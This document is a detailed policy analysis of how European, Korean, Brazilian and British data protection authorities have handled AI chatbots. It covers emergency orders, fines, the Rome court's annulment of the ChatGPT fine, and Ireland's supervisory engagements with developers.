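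1. Staff try the service and read its privacy policy. Anyone with a browser can see that a chatbot doesn't ask for a user's age.
2. They draft an order of a few pages. At this stage the authority needs good reason to suspect an infringement, not proof of one.
3. Someone signs it. Under the Garante's internal rules, the president can do this alone in urgent cases, and the four-member board ratifies the order later.
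4. The company blocks users in that country. The authority needs no technical equipment of its own, because the threat of a fine (and in Italy of criminal penalties) usually suffices.
5. The company, which is now losing users, comes to the authority with proposals.

In an ordinary investigation, the authority has to chase the company for answers, and the company loses nothing by being slow. Under an emergency order, delay hurts the company, so it has reason to go to the authority. An order also takes up little of the authority's few technical experts' time, since lawyers can handle a problem like a missing privacy notice.

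### Where the cost returns

A regulator's work grows once the company starts to cooperate. Between April and November 2023, the Garante and OpenAI exchanged at least eleven letters. Several concerned the information campaign. OpenAI bought space in two newspapers and arranged an interview with its chief technology officer without first agreeing the content with the Garante, which objected three days later. OpenAI then proposed television and radio messages. The Garante replied that these were unlikely to reach enough people, and refused to let OpenAI use the Garante's logo.

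Age checks took even longer. In May OpenAI described five possible methods, and in June the Garante told it to choose for itself. In September OpenAI chose Yoti, a company that can check identity documents or estimate someone's age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years. Garante staff then had to decide whether the estimates were accurate enough for age limits of 13 and 18.

Meanwhile, the authority has to turn its suspicions into findings that will survive in court. The GDPR helps because it requires a company to be able to show that it complies. OpenAI's first draft of a risk assessment for ChatGPT dated from 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch. The Garante therefore didn't need to inspect the training data to fault OpenAI for failing to prove that it had identified a legal ground before it began training. This saves a great deal of work, but it doesn't settle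 whether a developer that did its paperwork on time could lawfully have trained on the same data.

National law also sets deadlines. In July 2026 Italy's highest court, the Corte di Cassazione (2026), ruled on a €2,000 fine against a book publisher. It held that the Garante must notify a company of the alleged infringements within 120 days of establishing them, or within 360 days if the company is abroad. The period starts when the Garante can assess every element of the infringement, not when it first hears of the matter.

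The Garante sent OpenAI its notice on 26 January 2024, 302 days after the emergency order, so it would have met the longer deadline even if that deadline had been counted from the order. But an office that issues three or four emergency orders in one year could have several such notices to finish the next year.

### The fine and the Rome court

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It announced the decision on 20 December. It found that OpenAI had not reported the breach, shown a legal ground for training, checked users' ages or carried out the campaign required in 2023, and that it had informed people poorly.

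OpenAI sued, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. The judge held that by November 2024 the Garante no longer had authority over the case.

In cross-border cases, a company's lead authority is the one in the member state where it has its main EU establishment. When ChatGPT came out, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so each national authority could act on its own. OpenAI created an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and Ireland's DPC formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its formal case against OpenAI 20 days before the DPC's recognition.

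The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended by 15 February 2024. It had sent Ireland only the part of the case about ongoing infringements. The judge rejected this distinction. She relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that pending cases pass to the new lead authority if a company sets up a main establishment in the EU before a final decision. The opinion isn't binding, but she regarded it as an authoritative guide.

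The EDPB had written that the issue arose "mainly" with continuing infringements, which the Garante took as a limit on the opinion. The judge disagreed because "mainly" does not mean "only". She added that if competence depended on whether an infringement was over, a court would have to study the merits before it knew whether the authority could act, and two authorities might each handle part of the same case. She also noted that other authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

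*Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal commentary on the judgment, argues that the judge took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could decide it. OpenAI's conduct at launch predates the Irish establishment that gives Ireland its powers over the company. If the argument is right, no authority can now punish that conduct. The EDPB's opinion, by contrast, envisages that the new lead authority will carry on with the pending case. But an opinion can't create powers that the GDPR doesn't give, and the commentary suggests that the CJEU may have to settle the matter.

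By March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum, no European authority other than Italy's Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. The Garante had not yet decided whether to appeal.

OpenAI created its Irish subsidiary six days before the emergency order, so it was not reacting to the ban. The Garante lost the case because it was slow. On the judge's reasoning, it could have issued a final decision before 15 February 2024, ten and a half months after the emergency order, but it took 19 months. After OpenAI answered its first questions in May 2023, the Garante took 140 days to send follow-up questions. It spent part of that time dealing with the campaign and the age checks, so the work created by the emergency order may have contributed to the Garante's losing the case over the fine.

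The defeat harmed the Garante less than one might expect. State lawyers represented it, and the judge left each side to pay its own costs because the question was new. The ruling does not affect the 2023 emergency order, because OpenAI challenged only the later decision. But Luka may now make a similar argument, because it told the Garante in May 2023 that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands.

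### DeepSeek

The Garante acted fastest against DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot that became very popular in January 2025. In *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, D'Ottavio traces the case to a complaint that Altroconsumo, an Italian consumer organisation, made at the end of that month. The Garante's order does not mention the complaint, and DeepSeek was widely covered in the news, so it is hard to know whether the complaint or the coverage mattered more.

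On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind DeepSeek what data they collected, from what sources and on what legal ground, and whether they kept it in China. It warned in its press notice *IA* of a possible risk to the data of millions of people in Italy. The companies had 20 days to reply but replied the next day. They wrote that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed the app from Italian app stores, and were not subject to the GDPR.

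On 30 January staff confirmed that the app had gone from the stores, but found that the website still worked and registered users could still log in. That day the board banned the companies from processing the data of people in Italy (*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025). It found that DeepSeek had failed to cooperate, to inform people properly, to set out its legal grounds, to keep data secure and to appoint a representative in the EU.

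The order shows signs of haste. The board dated DeepSeek's privacy policy to 5 December 2025, more than ten months after the order itself. It called the ban "definitive" while continuing the investigation, and declared DeepSeek's processing unlawful after two days. In the Replika and ChatGPT cases, the emergency orders were based on possible infringements, and the findings came later.

Because DeepSeek refused to engage, the case required few of the Garante's resources. The company offered no age check or campaign for the regulator to assess, and the Garante treated its short reply as evidence that it had failed to cooperate. Cross-Border Data Forum noted that the ban was still in force in March 2026. But the Garante obtained no improvements from DeepSeek, whereas OpenAI had given Italians new ways to object to the use of their data.

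A future fine is less secure than the ban. *Establish, Then Escape?* reports that about a dozen European authorities were investigating DeepSeek in parallel because the company had no establishment in the EU. If DeepSeek opened one and had it recognised a month before an authority issued a fine, the Rome court's reasoning would defeat that fine and every other pending case.

### South Korea and Brazil

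South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took a much narrower approach to the same ChatGPT breach. It established that the fault had exposed the data of 687 people in South Korea and that OpenAI had not reported this within the 24 hours that Korean law then allowed. The commission could prove the missed deadline with two dates and a count of the people affected. In July 2023, about four months after the breach, it fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, or less than €3,000. The fine was trivial for OpenAI, but the commission finished its case 15 months before the Garante did.

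The commission dealt with DeepSeek by persuasion. It sent the company questions on 31 January 2025, the day after the Italian ban, and recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app while bringing the service into line with Korean law. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to that law and stopped new downloads on 15 February. Existing users could keep using the app. In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. It recommended changes, and the app returned to the stores a few days later.

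DeepSeek cooperated with the Korean commission within weeks of telling the Italian regulator that Italian law did not apply to it. The commission had left DeepSeek a way to return to the market without first being found guilty. That may explain the difference, but DeepSeek may instead have cared more about South Korea or learned from what happened in Italy.

On 2 July 2024 Brazil's ANPD ordered Meta to suspend its use of Brazilians' personal data to train AI models, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it failed to comply. A privacy policy that took effect on 26 June had allowed Meta to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The ANPD objected to Meta's legal ground for using the data, the lack of clear information, the obstacles to opting out, and the use of children's data. It lifted the suspension at the end of August after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the opt-out form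 and exclude the data of under-18s for the time being.

This order was unusually effective because of its timing. The Garante acted on ChatGPT after OpenAI had finished training, when an order could not easily remove anyone's data from the model. Meta had announced its plans in advance, so the ANPD could intervene while most posts by Brazilians were still outside the model. A regulator cannot intervene that early if a developer collects data without announcing it.

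### The Belgian order

Belgium's data protection authority took up the training of a chatbot in response to an ordinary complaint. The complainants objected that an app for creating personalised chatbots was using people's conversations to train its AI without a valid legal ground. On 17 November 2026, the authority announced in *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD* that it had ordered the app to comply with the GDPR, but did not name the company.

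The authority accepted that the company had a legitimate interest in using ordinary data from the conversations to improve its model, that users could reasonably expect this use, and that the safeguards were adequate. But information about health, sexual orientation or religious belief has stronger protection under the GDPR, and the company needed users' explicit consent to train on it. The company had not obtained that consent, and it had not been open enough about what it did with the data.

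The authority issued a reprimand and gave the company four months to comply. If the company misses that deadline, it will owe €1,000 a day for each of the two infringements, or €730,000 a year. The parties had 30 days to appeal.

The order may be harder to follow than it sounds. People mention illnesses in the middle of conversations about work, so the company must either reliably filter out such remarks or ask every user for consent. Still, a complaint that could have affected only one person's data led to a ruling on how the app trains its model on data from all its users. The authority did this without an emergency order, and the company had already improved its privacy policy for ordinary data during the case.

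### The cases compared

The table includes one more Italian case, against Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports a fine of €158,000 for poor information, late paperwork and weak protection of minors. The dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*. "Not public" means the authority has not published the date needed for the calculation, and a dash means there is no known ruling.

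| Case | Trigger | Days from trigger to first measure | Months from first measure to final decision | Sanction | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy | Press reports, risk to children | Not public | 26 | €5m | Appeal pending in May 2025 |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Press reports of a data breach | 10 | 19 | €15m and a campaign | Annulled |
| ChatGPT, South Korea | The same breach | About 130 | Same decision | 3.6m won | – |
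| Meta, Brazil | New privacy policy, risk to children | 6 | Suspension lifted after 2 | None | – |
| Character.AI, Italy | Own initiative, reason not public | No emergency order | 20 from opening | €158,000 | – |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Complaint and publicity | A few | Investigation continued | Ban | – |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Publicity, perhaps the Italian ban | 15 from first questions | 2 | Recommendations | – |
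| Chatbot app, Belgium | Complaint | Not public | Not public | Reprimand, order, possible daily penalties | Appeal possible |

An emergency order evidently doesn't speed up the final decision. The Garante took 20 months to decide on Character.AI without one, and 19 months on ChatGPT and 26 on Replika with one. In the meantime, though, an order means that people in the country either lose access to the service or use a version that the company has altered. The two quickest results, in South Korea and Brazil, came from authorities that either asked a very narrow question or settled for promised changes.

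Triggers are harder to compare because most cases had more than one. Most involved press coverage, but newspapers tend to report on products with many users, and these products also draw more complaints and put more children at risk. Eight cases are too few to separate these causes.

### Why the Garante acted first

The Garante was the first to act against ChatGPT, even though the ICO had several times its staff. The ICO did not ban the chatbot, and neither did the authorities in France, Spain or Germany, which opened investigations after the Italian order. The EDPB set up a taskforce to coordinate them.

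The Garante's own record is better evidence against the idea that a regulator's size determines how it acts, because the same office chose very different tools within a few years. It moved against DeepSeek within days but spent 20 months on Character.AI without taking any emergency measure. In 2025 it also received reports about deepfakes (fake recordings or images of real people). According to Garante Privacy (2026), it investigated, found many services that produced them, and issued a formal warning to people who use such services, naming Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff as examples. Such a warning requires no negotiation with a developer.

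Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* (2026) counts the Garante among the most active authorities on AI and attributes uneven enforcement across the EU to differences in resources, expertise and national priorities. Resources probably matter more for finishing a case than for starting one. An office of 60 people could check a privacy policy and draft an order in ten days, but it is much less certain that the same office could also handle eleven letters, a hearing and a lawsuit while complaints kept arriving.

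The lack of a lead authority allowed Italy to issue its order against ChatGPT, but every other EU country could have done the same. Italy's order against Replika eight weeks earlier better explains why it went first. That order had given the Garante a procedure, a list of concerns and some experience of what happens when an American company receives such an order. The Garante also reused its wording, and its final decisions on ChatGPT and Replika define generative AI in much the same terms.

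The Garante's rules may also have helped, because its president can sign an order alone instead of waiting for the next board meeting. It may also have helped that state lawyers defend the Garante's decisions in court, since staff interviewed by FRA elsewhere complained about the expense of doing this. Neither advantage is likely to be unique to Italy, and neither explains the first decision to use an emergency order against a chatbot. That decision seems to have depended on a few people in Rome who were willing to risk being wrong in public.

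If so, a small authority can act quickly on frontier AI when its leaders want to. It would be sensible for the authority to decide beforehand who will check the company's promises, and to work out whether it can reach a final decision before the company opens an office in Dublin.

### The cases nobody opened

All of this evidence comes from cases that an authority chose to open. Nobody publishes a list of the chatbots that staff looked at and then left alone, so it is impossible to say how often a press report leads to an emergency order. The table would look the same whether the Garante acted on two of the 200 worrying AI products it read about in 2023, which would make press reports a weak trigger, or on two of three, which would make them a strong one.

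The durations are misleading in a similar way, because the table gives them only for finished cases. Several authorities opened investigations into ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and by March 2026 those that had not passed their files to Ireland had been investigating for almost three years. That is longer than any duration in the table, so an average of the finished cases would make authorities look faster than they are.

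A regulator may not publish a decision even when the case is nearly finished. The Cross-Border Data Forum article reports that, shortly after the Italian fine, a representative of another authority said its own decision on OpenAI was ready and would soon appear. Fifteen months later, it had not appeared. The authority may have sent its file to Ireland, lost confidence in its findings or moved the staff to other work, but outsiders cannot tell which.

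## Questioning developers instead of investigating them

Many dealings between regulators and AI developers never become formal cases. Ireland's DPC usually handles AI through supervisory engagement, in which it questions a developer and asks for changes.

LinkedIn's dealings with the DPC show why questioning developers appeals to a busy regulator. In 2024 the DPC fined LinkedIn €310 million over its use of members' data for advertising. LinkedIn appealed that November, and by the end of 2025 the High Court had heard only preliminary questions, such as whether it could consider new evidence. In March 2025, LinkedIn told the DPC that it planned to train generative AI on its European members' data from early November. The DPC raised concerns, and LinkedIn agreed to use less data and filter out some sensitive material. The DPC got those changes in eight months without issuing a decision that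 LinkedIn could appeal.

### How an engagement works

Either the regulator or the company can start the talks. The Data Protection Commission recorded 352 direct engagements with technology companies in 2025. It started 200 of them, and the companies started the other 152. In the AI cases it describes in detail, though, the company often approached the regulator first, as LinkedIn did about its training plans and OpenAI did about ChatGPT Agent.

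Companies have no general duty to tell the Data Protection Commission (DPC) about a new product. Article 35 of the GDPR requires them to write a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Under Article 36, they must consult the DPC only if that assessment finds a high risk they can't reduce, which few companies would want to put in writing. The DPC therefore relies on companies to volunteer their plans or on its own staff to notice them. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the DPC's review of its AI supervision from 2021 to 2025, calls this arrangement a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox". A sandbox is a scheme in which companies develop a product under a regulator's supervision.

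DPC staff read the impact assessment and the company's descriptions of its safeguards. If the company relies on legitimate interests, they also look at how it weighed those interests against people's rights. They may also ask to see the product, as they did with ChatGPT Agent, which can compare flight prices or book a restaurant table for a user. OpenAI had assured the DPC that it had guardrails, and staff asked for a demonstration of the system's back end to see how they worked. A demonstration is better evidence than a document, although the company still runs it.

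The DPC then sends recommendations, and the company replies with changes. If the changes satisfy the DPC, it takes no further action for now, though it may require a report after launch on how well the safeguards work. It avoids calling the result lawful, and wrote that it "has not approved or found compliant" LinkedIn's or Meta's use of people's data to train AI.

A recommendation has no legal force, so a company can ignore it and launch anyway. The DPC can then order the company to hand over information, open a formal inquiry or go to court. Dale Sunderland, one of Ireland's three data protection commissioners, told a conference in May 2026 that companies had mostly accepted its recommendations. He gave X as the exception, which the DPC took to court over its training of the chatbot Grok, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* (2026).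 Before the DPC had tested its powers on AI, its two top officials warned that it could force companies to change their business models, according to The Echo's *Tech giants working closely on AI compliance, says Data Protection Commission*.

Such warnings give the recommendations much of their weight. A developer that thinks the regulator has no staff for an inquiry, or would lose in court, has less reason to make concessions. A small authority can save a lot of work by negotiating, but it probably has to bring a formal case occasionally so that companies keep taking the negotiations seriously.

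### The Irish figures

Between 2021 and 2025 the Data Protection Commission dealt with about 180 AI products and services, an average of 36 a year. It reported a significant increase over the period, which it attributed partly to generative AI (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The companies included Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, and the products ranged from large language models to age checks and facial recognition.

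AI accounted for 25% of all the DPC's engagement with companies and other organisations, and generative AI for 79% of that, according to figures Deputy Commissioner Cathal Ryan presented in May 2026 (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*). About a fifth of all engagement therefore concerned generative AI.

The 25% may be a share of all the DPC's supervisory engagements or only of those in one sector. The DPC had 1,222 engagements in 2025, including talks with charities, schools and hospitals. A quarter of these would be about 305, far more than the 180 AI products of the whole five years, but the two figures could both be right because one product can take several engagements. In the Law Society of Ireland's account, Sunderland spoke of one in four matters before "the supervision team", which may mean only the unit for multinational technology companies. That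 unit's sector had 498 engagements in 2025, a quarter of which would be about 125.

Most of the AI engagements led to recommendations, most commonly about transparency, meaning what companies tell people about the use of their data. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) puts the share involving transparency at 72%. Some companies had argued for secrecy, for example because criminals who knew how a fraud detection system worked could evade it. The DPC's other main concern was whether legitimate interests could justify AI training.

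These totals measure activity, so a product counts toward the 180 whether the developer abandoned half its plan or received no recommendations. Still, the DPC could hardly have handled so many products by formal inquiry, since it issued only four final decisions in large-scale inquiries in 2025. Engagements also seem to take little work on average, since there were only 280 meetings for the 1,222 engagements. Engagement plausibly saves staff time, but the DPC hasn't published the hours its staff spent on engagements or inquiries.

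### What the companies changed

The table sets out four engagements about AI, using the account in the DPC's annual report.

| Product | Talks began | EU launch | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI training | By June 2024 | May 2025 | Clearer notices, easier objection form, longer notice period, filters |
| LinkedIn's AI training | March 2025 | November 2025 | Less data from a shorter period, filters, better notices, more protection for under-18s |
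| ChatGPT Agent | February 2025 | July 2025 | Clearer notices and help pages |
| Etsy's customer service chatbot | March 2025 | September 2025 | Link to a help page, stated retention periods |

LinkedIn gave up the most. It reduced the kinds of data it would use and the period they would cover, and it added filters to exclude content from certain pages and groups, including trade union content. The changes to ChatGPT Agent were better explanations, including a reminder to users to monitor an agent with so much authority to act for them. The reminder is useful to users but does nothing for other people whose messages the agent may read.

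Meta planned to start training its models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024. noyb complained to authorities in 11 European countries. The DPC asked Meta to pause, and Meta agreed on 14 June, before training began. The DPC then asked the EDPB for a common position, which the EDPB set out in its December 2024 opinion on AI models. Meta sent new documents in February 2025 and started training at the end of May.

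The 11-month delay gave users more time to object, and Meta notified them in both 2024 and 2025. It made its objection form easier to use and available inside the apps. It also told people how to switch all their old posts to private, which would keep those posts out of the training data. But Meta still trains on a person's public posts unless that person acts, so anyone who missed the notices was included.

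Britain offers a rough comparison. The ICO also asked Meta to pause in June 2024, and Meta resumed its plans there in September, with a simpler objection form, after much shorter talks. EU users waited about eight months longer than British users. The EU authorities spent some of that time reaching agreement with one another, so closer questioning by the DPC does not account for all of the delay.

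### Private messages and AI agents

Several large technology companies had planned to train their models on private messages reached through AI agents. If a user connected an agent to an email account, for example, the company would train on what the agent extracted. On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that the companies had committed, after some weeks of talks, not to train on private communications (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools*, 2026). An inquiry would have taken years, and by then the messages could have been in several generations of models.

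The DPC also took a firmer legal position than it had with Meta and LinkedIn. It called training on private communications a serious intrusion on users and non-users, and declared the practice incompatible with the GDPR. Although the statement is not binding, other developers now know what to expect from the DPC.

The commitments cover only training, so an agent may still read and summarise an email from someone who never agreed to it. The man in the earlier example, whose friend's agent read his message about depression, would still have the same complaint. The DPC said it would continue to look at other problems with agents.

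The DPC had less success with health data and other specially protected information. Only some of the companies promised not to train on it, and talks continue. The DPC told them that they may not use such data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR". That condition applies to all personal data and leaves open what compliance would require. Belgium's authority gave a more useful answer two weeks earlier by requiring the chatbot app to get users' explicit consent.

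Because the DPC did not name the companies, readers can't look up which products the promises cover, compare the promises with a privacy policy, or tell whether a company that later changes its terms has broken its promise.

### Britain and South Korea

The ICO began its talks with 11 developers of foundation models by requesting information. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, it expected to finish the talks early in the financial year that began in April. Ten of the developers had changed their data practices by October. That number is high, but it has the same weakness as Ireland's 180, because a new paragraph in a privacy notice and the removal of medical posts from a training set both count as a change.

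The ICO's earlier case against Snap was more public. In 2023 Snap added My AI, a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology, to Snapchat, which many teenagers use. The ICO opened a formal investigation and issued a preliminary enforcement notice in October 2023, after provisionally finding that Snap had not properly assessed the risks, especially to users aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have forced Snap to stop processing data for My AI in Britain until it had assessed them properly. Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a fine or a ban.

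The ICO used a formal threat against Snap to get the kind of result regulators usually get through talks. Through the notice, the ICO told the public what it suspected and gave Snap a clear reason to cooperate. But My AI was already in use when the ICO acted, and it stayed available throughout. The ICO also judged success by the quality of a risk assessment. A better assessment may lead a company to make a chatbot safer for a 14-year-old, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will do so.

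South Korea has written a version of engagement into law. Since September 2023 its Personal Information Protection Commission has been able to inspect a service to prevent harm, without first suspecting an infringement. It used this power on six AI providers: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Korean companies Naver and Wrtn. In March 2024 it reported that training data taken from the web could include national identity numbers and card details, and that users often didn't know that people might read their conversations to improve the service. The commission recommended clearer warnings and better removal of such numbers, and it offered to send developers the addresses of web pages where it had found the numbers exposed.

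The commission's review of DeepSeek in 2025 was also a preventive inspection. Under the Korean rules, a company that accepts a recommendation is treated as if it had received a corrective order, and must report on what it has done. The Irish method has no such step. A developer can still refuse the Korean commission's recommendation, in which case the commission can open an ordinary investigation, but a developer that accepts can't quietly drop the change later. The commission also named the six providers and published its main recommendations, so regulators evidently don't need to offer confidentiality to get large developers to cooperate.

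### The price of informality

The best argument for engagement is that it can work early. LinkedIn and Meta changed their plans before the planned training had used European users' posts, whereas the Garante's order against ChatGPT came too late to keep personal data out of training. Developers are also more willing to show an unfinished product to a regulator that isn't about to fine them for it. A recommendation needs no proof of an infringement, so staff can raise a doubt about a new technology long before they could win a case about it.

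Questioning works least well on the companies that most need scrutiny. A developer that shows its plans to the DPC nine months ahead is probably fairly careful already, while the regulator may not notice a company with no European office and no wish to talk until after launch. DeepSeek's reply to the Garante would have ended a voluntary engagement immediately.

Confidential talks also leave the law unsettled. A formal decision against Meta would have tested whether a company can train on years of public posts under legitimate interests, and a court could have corrected the DPC if it was wrong. Instead, Meta announced in April 2025 that the EDPB's opinion had confirmed its original approach was lawful, while the DPC maintained that it had approved nothing. A smaller developer with the same question can read the general advice in the DPC's review of its AI work but has no ruling to rely on.

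The people whose data is at stake have no part in the talks, and if they think the DPC settled for too little, they have no decision to appeal. They can still complain about the finished product, but the DPC would then have to judge a service that its own staff had helped to shape, after telling the company that it saw no need for further action. It could still find an infringement, but that would be uncomfortable. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC Annual Report* (2025) also puts fostering innovation alongside responsible use of personal data, and these two aims can conflict.

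Almost everything the public knows about the results comes from the regulator. In its *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025), the Data Protection Commission (DPC) entered its AI strategy for an international privacy award and credited the strategy with having "facilitated responsible" innovation. The companies themselves write the follow-up reports. After Meta began using facial recognition to catch scam advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces, the DPC required it to report on how well the safeguards worked. The DPC chose to publish the finding that some public figures and their teams had given Meta positive feedback. A count of the scams caught and the people wrongly matched would have been more useful.

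### Would the companies have changed anyway?

A company that revises a privacy notice after talking to a regulator might have revised it anyway, perhaps because its own lawyers had asked for the same change or a newspaper had embarrassed it. Meta had several reasons to improve its objection form, including noyb's complaints and Brazil's order in July 2024 over the same kind of training.

The type of change offers a clue to whether outside pressure caused it. Developers want training data, so LinkedIn is unlikely to have cut its own supply without such pressure. Companies that dropped private messages must also have given up something of value. Etsy gave up almost nothing by linking to a help page and might well have added the link unprompted. Meta's public position suggests that the DPC did influence its changes, because a company that thought its first plan was lawful had little legal reason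 to improve it by itself.

Documents would be stronger evidence. The DPC holds the plan a company first submitted, its own recommendations and the final version. After launch, it could publish a short comparison, with trade secrets removed, showing which recommendations the company accepted, weakened or refused. Refusals would be especially informative, because if companies accept every recommendation, the authority may be very persuasive or may be asking only for what they are happy to give. Developers could learn to manipulate the comparison by asking for more data than they want and then giving up the surplus. Internal planning documents from before the first meeting would help expose this, and the DPC could demand them in a formal inquiry.

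LinkedIn's launches in other countries can also help show whether the talks led it to shorten the data period. If it used the shorter period everywhere, it may have had its own reasons. If it did so only in Europe, the cause was either the talks or European law, and a comparison with a country that had similar law but no talks would help show which.

An authority that can't question every developer could also choose some of them at random. Suppose it knows of 40 routine launches but has the staff to question only 20 of the companies. It picks the 20 at random, questions them, and later tests all 40 products for the same thing, such as whether an objection form works. If 15 of the 20 questioned companies pass and 12 of the other 20 do too, the questioning accounts for only about three of the passes, and with numbers this small even those three could be luck. The authority would have to leave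 obviously dangerous products out of the draw and examine them all.

Testing whether companies have kept the December commitments is a separate job. DPC staff could send messages containing invented phrases to accounts connected to an agent, then check whether a later model reproduces them. A reproduced phrase would be strong evidence of a broken promise, but its absence would prove little, because models rarely repeat a sentence that appeared only once in their training data. To confirm that the companies are keeping private messages out of that data, the DPC would need to inspect the records of what went into it, which requires the technical staff that Sunderland was asking for in May.

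## Who takes a case that crosses borders

The GDPR puts one lead authority in charge of each company's cross-border cases. Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the talks that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) holds with them affect people in 30 countries (the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which also apply the GDPR). This arrangement can spare small authorities a lot of work, but only if the company has an establishment in the EU and the lead authority has time for the case.

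### How a case reaches the lead authority

Suppose someone in Vienna complains about a chatbot that people use all over Europe.

1. The Austrian authority checks whether the case is cross-border. It is if the processing substantially affects people in more than one member state.
2. The authority works out where the company has its main establishment. This is normally its central administration in the EU, unless another EU office takes the decisions about personal data. Registering a subsidiary isn't enough, as PPC Land explains in its coverage of OpenAI, because an establishment needs real and lasting activity.
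3. The authority sends the complaint to its counterpart in that country, for example Ireland's DPC, which investigates as lead authority.
4. The DPC sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object.
5. If the DPC doesn't accept an objection, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision.
6. If the DPC finds an infringement, it issues the decision to the company. If it rejects the complaint, the Austrian authority issues the rejection, so that the complainant can sue in Austria.

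Because of the last step, the Vienna regulator's 58 employees may have to go to court to defend a rejection that officials in Dublin wrote. They also have to pass letters back and forth, and read the draft if they want to influence it. But they don't have to do the expensive work of questioning the developer, studying its model or defending a fine against its lawyers.

OpenAI got its Italian fine annulled by arguing that only the lead authority may act on cross-border processing, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm explains. But another authority can ask to keep a complaint that concerns only its own country. It can also impose an emergency order in its own territory for up to three months, even against a company that another authority supervises. Norway's authority did this to Meta in July 2023, when it banned advertising based on tracking Norwegians' behaviour. That October, the European Data Protection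 Board instructed Meta's lead authority, the Irish Data Protection Commission, to extend the ban to all 30 countries in the European Economic Area. A small authority can therefore force the lead authority to take up a case, though it has to do the early work itself.

If a developer has no establishment in the EU, there is no lead authority. The developer must appoint a representative in the EU, but a representative doesn't count as an establishment. Each authority can then act on its own territory, as Italy did against ChatGPT, or wait for another to act. DeepSeek had no lead authority either, and about a dozen authorities investigated it in parallel.

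Developers have reasons besides lower legal costs to prefer a single supervisor. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* notes that many people consider Ireland's Data Protection Commission slow and lenient. But Ireland also attracts technology companies through such things as low taxes and the English language, so a company's choice of Dublin is weak evidence that it wanted a lenient regulator.

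Britain left this system when it left the EU. The ICO can't pass a case to Dublin even if the company is Irish.

### Three complaints about ChatGPT

Complaints about ChatGPT's false statements show how much depends on the date of a complaint and the company it names.

noyb's Austrian complaint about a public figure's date of birth came in April 2024, two months after the DPC had recognised OpenAI's Irish establishment. The Austrian authority sent it to Ireland, where it arrived that September. The DPC was still handling it in March 2025. The transfer alone took about five months, during which nobody was investigating why ChatGPT kept getting a date wrong.

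When noyb complained in Norway in March 2025, it tried to keep the case from going to Ireland by directing the complaint at OpenAI's American company and arguing that the Irish office was not solely responsible for decisions about the product. If the Norwegian authority accepts this argument, it can keep the case; otherwise, the complaint belongs in Dublin with the Austrian one. The harm is easier to see here than in the Austrian complaint about a wrong birthday, because ChatGPT had described a real man as the murderer of his children. The OECD's *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classifies it as harm that has already occurred.

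The oldest complaint is the Polish one, which Łukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, made in August 2023 after ChatGPT invented parts of his biography. He wrote on his blog that he had not gone to the Irish authority, partly because of the timing and partly because OpenAI's Irish company had no power to decide how OpenAI used personal data. France's CNIL had made the same argument about Google's Irish company in 2019, when it fined Google €50 million without waiting for the Irish authority.

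Poland's data protection authority, UODO, opened proceedings on ChatGPT and predicted they would be difficult because OpenAI was outside the EU and even researchers did not yet understand the technology well. In May 2025 its president said a decision would come within weeks (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*). Ten months later, Cross-Border Data Forum reported that no European authority except Italy's had issued a decision on ChatGPT.

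The Rome court's judgment came at the end of those ten months, so it can't explain the Polish delay, but it does make a Polish decision riskier now. An Italian ruling doesn't bind Polish judges, but OpenAI could also argue in Warsaw that the case passed to Ireland in February 2024. If the court agreed, the Polish authority would have spent two and a half years on a case it had no power to decide.

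Nobody has judged any of these three complaints unfounded, and the Austrian authority forwarded the one it received, as the rules require. Yet the complainants are worse off than the bank customer in Hesse, who at least received a decision he could challenge in court.

### The tools for sharing the work

The EDPB set up its ChatGPT taskforce in April 2023, after the Italian ban, so that national authorities could share information. The members drew up a common questionnaire for OpenAI, so none of them had to write its own. In May 2024 they published a report with preliminary views. They acknowledged in a footnote that authorities should transfer pending cases about continuing infringements to the lead authority, which by then was the DPC. The taskforce has no power to decide a case or order a member to finish one.

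In February 2025, less than two weeks after Italy banned DeepSeek, the EDPB widened the taskforce's remit to AI enforcement in general. It also planned a quick response team for urgent matters. This suits AI cases, because an authority that learns about a new chatbot from the newspapers can ask the others within days whether any of them has already written to the developer.

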